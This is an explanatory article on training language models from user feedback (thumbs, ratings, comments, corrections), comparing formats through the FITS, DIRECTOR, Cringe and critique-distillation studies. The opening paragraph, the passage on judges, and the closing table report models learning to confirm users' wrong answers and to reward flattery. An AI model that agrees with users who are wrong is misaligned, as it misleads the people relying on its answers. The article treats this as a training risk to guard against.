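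Training on accurate corrections can teach a model to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which a model was trained on arithmetic problems where the user's answer was always right, and it learned to confirm wrong answers as well. Developers who train on conversations where the model accepts a correction should therefore include some where the user is wrong and the model politely keeps its answer.

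### Partial fixes, unedited replies and private facts

Users often stop editing once a text is good enough for them, so the edited version may still have flaws. The developer can reduce their effect by training only on the words that changed, or by using the original and edited versions as a preference pair. Having a model finish the correction is riskier because, as Li and colleagues warn, rewriting tends to change organisation, detail and style that nobody complained about. Their method instead has a copy of the model read the correction and predict each next word of the original reply. The trained model learns to match those predictions without seeing the correction.

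An unedited reply is also ambiguous. Misra and colleagues assign it an edit cost of zero, which makes sense if the user went on to use the text. Suppose 100 people receive a bad summary. Thirty edit it, with an edit cost of 0.45 each, 20 use it unchanged, and 50 close the window without using it. The average edit cost is 0.135 across all 100 people, but 0.27 among the 50 who used the summary. If the summary had been even worse and all 100 had left, the recorded cost would have been zero.

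Some systems make the opposite mistake and treat inaction as rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding tool that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) separates accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions and measures how much accepted text stays in the file. Even a dismissal may not be due to the model, since dismissals per user fell by 22.4% with the same model when the editor stopped showing ignored suggestions again. A chat product could count a draft as accepted only if the user copies or sends it, though people also send drafts they haven't read.

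Corrections may contain facts that only the user knows. Someone editing an email might add a colleague's illness or an unannounced price. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce those words, so it could later reveal them to someone else. This training also teaches the model to supply details that weren't in the prompt, which encourages it to invent them. Removing names only partly protects private information and doesn't address the invented details. It is safer to drop any correction that adds specific facts the model could not have found in the conversation or a public source.

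### Checking corrections before training

The wrong growth figure is easy to check because the annual report is in the conversation. A program can search the report for 21%, and a person or a model can confirm that it refers to sales. For code, the developer can run tests on both versions and keep the correction only if it passes at least as many as the original. A language model without such evidence is less reliable, and it is probably weakest where corrections are most useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare repaired and unrepaired answers. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it had also fixed the error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

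Asking the judge a narrower question can help. When it received an explanation of the planted error and decided whether a new answer fixed it, its verdicts agreed well with a person's (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But this only checks that the answer contains the requested change, so if a user wrongly asks for 12%, an answer with 12% would pass.

The judge should not know which version came from the user, since models tend to give in to users. The developer can show the judge both versions in random order, without the user's explanation, and ask which one the evidence supports. If the judge can't tell, an expert can decide, or the developer can leave the example out.

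For common questions, the developer can wait to use a correction until two people have made it independently. In the invented example with 95% true statements, this would reduce the share of wrong corrections from 66% to 16%, because two people are much less likely to make the same mistake by chance. It wouldn't help with popular misconceptions, where people's mistakes aren't independent. It would also exclude most corrections to private documents, which usually only one person sees.

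## The formats compared on the same task

Studies of a single format use different models and tasks, so their results can't show which format helps most. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) at Meta compared formats more directly by collecting several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. The JUICER experiments reused their dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search).

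### How FITS collected feedback

The researchers asked 152 crowdworkers what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet. This produced 1,108 tasks, such as finding small hypoallergenic dogs or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then picked a task and worked through it with a chatbot.

After every reply, they marked it as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they described the problem in their own words, chose its cause from a menu and supplied a fix:

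- If the chatbot had searched for the wrong thing, they wrote a better search query.
- If it had overlooked something useful in the search results, they selected the relevant passage.
- If the problem lay elsewhere, they wrote a better reply.

The chatbot used the fix in its next turn, so even a poor model could make progress. Other crowdworkers later checked the conversations and found that 90.4% had completed the task.

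The dataset has over 14,000 dialogues and 210,000 messages. Its first training set contains 38,523 chatbot replies, each labeled satisfactory or not. Crowdworkers wrote a better reply for 6,601 of them, wrote a better search query for 5,179 and selected a passage for 6,875. The queries and passages mark failures in the search step. They come from the same conversations as the better replies but concern different chatbot replies. There are almost six times as many satisfaction labels as better replies.

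### How each format trained the models

The main experiments used two models with about 3 billion parameters each. BlenderBot 2 writes a search query and then uses the retrieved documents to write its reply. SeeKeR does the same, but writes out the relevant knowledge before replying.

The researchers trained the models to copy the corrections as replies, and could add replies that crowdworkers had marked as good. For comments, they trained the model to predict the comment as a separate task, as Hancock and colleagues had done with corrections. They used the better queries to train the part of each model that writes queries. They could train SeeKeR's knowledge step directly on the selected passages. BlenderBot 2 has no such step, so they trained it to predict the passages as a separate task.

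The researchers used the binary labels in three methods: reranking, reward-based learning and DIRECTOR. In reranking, the model writes several replies and a reward model picks one. In reward-based learning, the model is fine-tuned on the replies the reward model ranks highest.

### DIRECTOR

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) added a second output to a language model. The usual output gives the probability of each possible next word, and the new one estimates the chance that each word is suitable. Both outputs share nearly all of the model's parameters. Ordinary text trains the first output, and labelled text trains the second.

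When the model writes, it combines the two:

$$P(x_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the next word, $P_{\text{LM}}$ is its ordinary probability and $P_{\text{class}}$ is the chance that it is suitable. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the influence of the second output, which has no effect when $\gamma=0$.

Suppose a user wants a small hypoallergenic dog and the reply has reached "you could get a". The probabilities below are invented.

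| Next word | Ordinary probability | Chance of being suitable | Combined, $\gamma=1$ | Combined, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 50% | 0.2 | 21% | 6% |
| poodle | 30% | 0.9 | 57% | 78% |
| all others | 20% | 0.5 | 21% | 16% |

Reranking can't help if all the finished replies recommend a Labrador, but DIRECTOR can choose a different word while generating the reply. In a test with toxic messages, a classifier judged 61% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 75% after reranking and 90% with DIRECTOR. DIRECTOR was also much faster than two methods that run a separate model during generation.

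When a dislike applies to a whole reply, DIRECTOR, like Cringe, also penalises the correct words in it, so the model needs many examples to learn which words caused the dislike.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers held new conversations with the retrained models and marked each reply. The table shows the share they considered good.

| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
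| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Binary labels, reward-based learning | 36.4% | not tested |
| Binary labels, reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Binary labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrections | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Step-level reports | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Step-level reports and binary labels, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Step-level reports were the best single format on both models. They reduced complaints about search queries from 12.1% to 8.4% for BlenderBot 2 and from 11.9% to 8.6% for SeeKeR, while the other formats used alone had little effect on these complaints. After this training, SeeKeR also used its search results better, but BlenderBot 2 used them slightly worse, perhaps because it has no separate knowledge step to train.

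Binary labels with DIRECTOR worked better than corrections on SeeKeR but worse on BlenderBot 2. One possible reason is that about 70% of the FITS conversations involved versions of BlenderBot 2, so the corrections mostly addressed its mistakes. Another is that DIRECTOR depends on the model to suggest good words, and SeeKeR was the stronger model to begin with. The study doesn't test either explanation.

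Xu and colleagues tested whether each retrained model differed significantly from its own starting point, but they did not test the differences between formats. For SeeKeR, every gain was significant, including the 2.9 points from corrections, except the 2.0 points from comments. If crowdworkers judged similar numbers of replies for each version, the cut-off for significance was between 2.0 and 2.9 points.

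By that rough standard, DIRECTOR's 3.3-point lead over corrections on SeeKeR would probably be significant, but corrections' 2.5-point lead on BlenderBot 2 is borderline. Step-level reports clearly beat corrections on SeeKeR, by 4.5 points, but their 1.7-point lead on BlenderBot 2 could easily be chance, as could their 1.2-point lead over binary labels on SeeKeR.

Binary labels did less well on the score out of five that crowdworkers gave at the end of each conversation. Training on them with DIRECTOR barely changed the score for BlenderBot 2 (3.09 to 3.07) or SeeKeR (3.52 to 3.48), even though more of the replies were good. Corrections raised it to 3.37 for BlenderBot 2 but lowered it slightly for SeeKeR. Combining step-level reports with binary labels gave the highest score on both models, at 3.38 and 3.73.

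On BlenderBot 2, combining step-level reports with binary labels gained 13.8 points in good replies, about the sum of their separate gains (8.8 and 4.6). The two formats evidently helped with different problems there. On SeeKeR, their benefits overlapped more, and the combined gain was 9.8 points, compared with 13.6 for the separate gains added together.

The feedback also seems useful for larger models. The 175-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, which was trained on step-level reports from the small models' conversations, gave good replies 64.8% of the time. A general language model of the same size, with a few examples in its prompt, did so 43.0% of the time. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other dialogue data, so the difference can't all be attributed to the reports.

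### Separating the format from the algorithm

With the same binary labels, the choice of algorithm changed the share of good replies by up to 1.8 points, enough to change some rankings. On BlenderBot 2, binary labels did better than comments when used with DIRECTOR but worse when used with reranking. The reversal between binary labels and corrections is more consistent, because it appears with every algorithm the crowdworkers tested.

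Adolphs and colleagues used the binary labels from FITS in their Cringe experiments, so more algorithms can be compared. The measure is overlap with human-written answers on the FITS test sets, averaged the same way for every row. All the models started from BlenderBot 2.

| Training | Overlap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9 |
| Step-level reports | 15.3 |
| Corrections | 15.9 |
| Comments | 16.0 |
| Binary labels, reranking | 16.0 |
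| Binary labels, DIRECTOR | 16.7 |
| Binary labels, Cringe | 17.8 |

A better algorithm for the binary labels raised the overlap score by 1.8 points, more than the gap between step-level reports and comments. But overlap is a poor guide to what people want, since the crowdworkers preferred the model trained on step-level reports to the ones trained on comments or corrections. Nobody has compared the formats using the best available algorithm for each, so the low score for comments may partly reflect a crude way of using them. Xu and colleagues also say that a better method might change that result.

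### Marking passages or choosing between replies

A user could also select the part of a reply that they like or dislike. This takes more effort than giving a thumbs up or down but less than rewriting the reply. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared this format with choosing the better of two replies.

Four annotators read pairs of replies to difficult questions about long documents. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong", and chose the better reply. In 277 replies, they marked 1,303 passages as disliked and 145 as liked. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had written the replies, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a preference pair, with the new version as the better reply.

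People compared the trained models on 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Choices between two replies | 1465 |
| Rewrites of the first disliked passage only | 1525 |
| Original reply and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Each rewriting step, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 |
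| Each rewriting step, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The model trained on rewrites (the last row) scored 169 points higher than the one trained on choices between replies, which means people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The 95% interval runs from about 51% to 81%, so it is fairly clear that the rewrites model is better, but not by how much. The number of pairs explains little of the gap, since cutting them to 277 lowered the score by only 14 points.

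The marks may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers picked the best training loss for each kind of data and used a different one for the rewrites. They also fine-tuned the model on the final rewrites first, although this had almost no effect by itself. More seriously, they didn't test rewrites that the model made without human marks. If the model could find most of the weak passages by itself, the annotators' work would add less than the scores suggest.

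Marking passages and giving reasons took little extra time, 455 seconds per pair compared with 419 for a choice alone. Most of that time presumably went on reading two long replies, which annotators had to do either way. A chat user normally reads one reply and can click a thumb in a second, so the relative increase in time would be much larger. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether users would mark passages instead of clicking a thumb, perhaps only the one or two they feel strongly about.

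### Critiques of each reasoning step

More detailed feedback can also help with mathematics. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on hard problems. For the binary version, they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model makes eight attempts at a problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. An attempt scored 1 if its answer was right and 0 if wrong.

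For the detailed version, a larger model acted as critic. It read the attempt and a reference solution, copied the correct steps word for word, and replaced the first wrong step with a correct one. The small model then read this critique and estimated the probability of each word in its original attempt again. The training signal for a word $y_t$ was

$$A_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

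where $c$ is the critique and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to that word. If a digit had a probability of 0.6 before the critique and 0.06 after it, the signal is −2.3 and training makes the digit less likely. A word that the critique supports gets a positive signal. Li and colleagues use a similar method for users' corrections.

At their best points in training, the model trained with critiques solved 35.8% of the test problems and the model trained with binary rewards solved 19.7%, averaged over 12 attempts per problem. This 16-point gap overstates the advantage of critiques, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best point for each method. At the end of training, the gap was about 8 points. The test had only 30 problems, so a 16-point gap is about five problems.

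The choice of problems also favoured critiques. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of cases. GRPO then gets no training signal because the attempts all have the same score, but a critique can still identify the wrong step.

A third version tests the feedback itself better than the binary version, which used a different algorithm from the critique version. The third version used the critique version's algorithm but gave the model the reference solution to read instead of a critique. It reached 30.6%, about 5 points below the critique version, though that is a gap of only one to two problems. The reference solution often took a different route from the attempt, so training also discouraged correct steps that were merely worded differently.

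The wording of the critique mattered too. If the critic quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the small model tended to copy the mistake. If the critic called a step correct without repeating it, training made the model less likely to produce that step. A comment such as "the growth figure is wrong" repeats none of the correct text, so a developer would probably have to expand it before using this method.

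### What changes with unpaid users

The feedback in these experiments came from paid people or a model that always gave what was requested, not from unpaid users of a live product. In FITS, every reply got a label, whereas users of public chatbots judge only a few percent of replies and choose which ones. The crowdworkers also worked on tasks from a list, so they had less reason than real users to care about the answers.

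Xu and colleagues warn that requests for detailed feedback could put people off using a product, which would also reduce feedback. They think simple labels or comments in the chat might work best with the public. FITS doesn't show whether they are right, because it measured how useful each kind of feedback was once collected, not how much of it people would volunteer.

Unpaid feedback may also be less accurate, because crowdworkers often disagreed with the clicks of BlenderBot 3's users. Xu and colleagues showed that such feedback is still usable when they trained BlenderBot 3x on it, but they did not compare the four formats.

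### Many thumbs or a few corrections

The choice between formats depends partly on how many people notice a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model swaps the digits of a figure in 2% of its summaries, writing 12% for 21%. Without this fault, 30% of the thumbs on its summaries are dislikes. The fault raises that share by $d$, because some users notice the error and click thumbs down instead of up. One in 20 of those users also supplies the right figure.

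With the formula for A/B tests, the number of thumbs needed to detect the extra dislikes is about

$$N_{\text{thumbs}}=\frac{7.84\,p(1-p)}{0.02\,d^2},$$

where $p=0.3+d$ is the share of dislikes among summaries with swapped digits. Suppose five corrections of swapped digits are enough for the developer to spot the pattern. They will arrive, on average, by the time users have judged

$$N_{\text{corrections}}=\frac{5}{0.02\times d\times 0.05}$$

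summaries.

| Extra dislikes caused by the fault | Judged summaries needed, using thumbs | Judged summaries needed, using corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 2,450 | 25,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 36,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 840,000 | 500,000 |

Thumbs are quicker than corrections when many users notice the fault, but slower when very few do. If half as many users notice it, the developer needs about four times as many thumbs but waits only twice as long for the corrections.

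To count dislikes on summaries with swapped digits, the developer also has to suspect the problem already and check the figures against the reports. A correction shows both the wrong figure and the right one. But if only one in 200 users who noticed the error supplied a correction, the developer would have to wait ten times as long for corrections, and thumbs would be quicker in all three rows.

The best results in FITS came from combining binary labels with more detailed feedback, and a product can collect both. FITS didn't train on numeric ratings, so the comparison of all four formats below also draws on the other studies described above.

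| Format | Effort for the user | What it reveals | Usual processing | Training use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | One click | Approval or disapproval, without a reason | Remove spam, limit each account's influence, correct for selection bias | Reward model for likes; KTO, Cringe or DIRECTOR | Rewards flattery and errors that users miss |
| Ratings | One click and a choice of number | Strength of approval, without a reason | Adjust for strict and lenient users | Reward model that predicts the rating; methods for unpaired feedback that accept a number | The same number means different things to different people |
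| Comments | A typed sentence | What went wrong, sometimes how to fix it | Separate general faults from personal taste; convert into a label or revised reply | Fine-tuning on revised replies; preference pairs; expansion into step-by-step critiques | The developer's model misreads the comment or applies one person's taste to everyone |
| Corrections | Rewriting some or all of the reply | The change the user wanted, but not always why | Check facts, remove private details, separate general faults from personal taste | Supervised fine-tuning; preference pairs | The model learns users' mistakes and any faults they left in |
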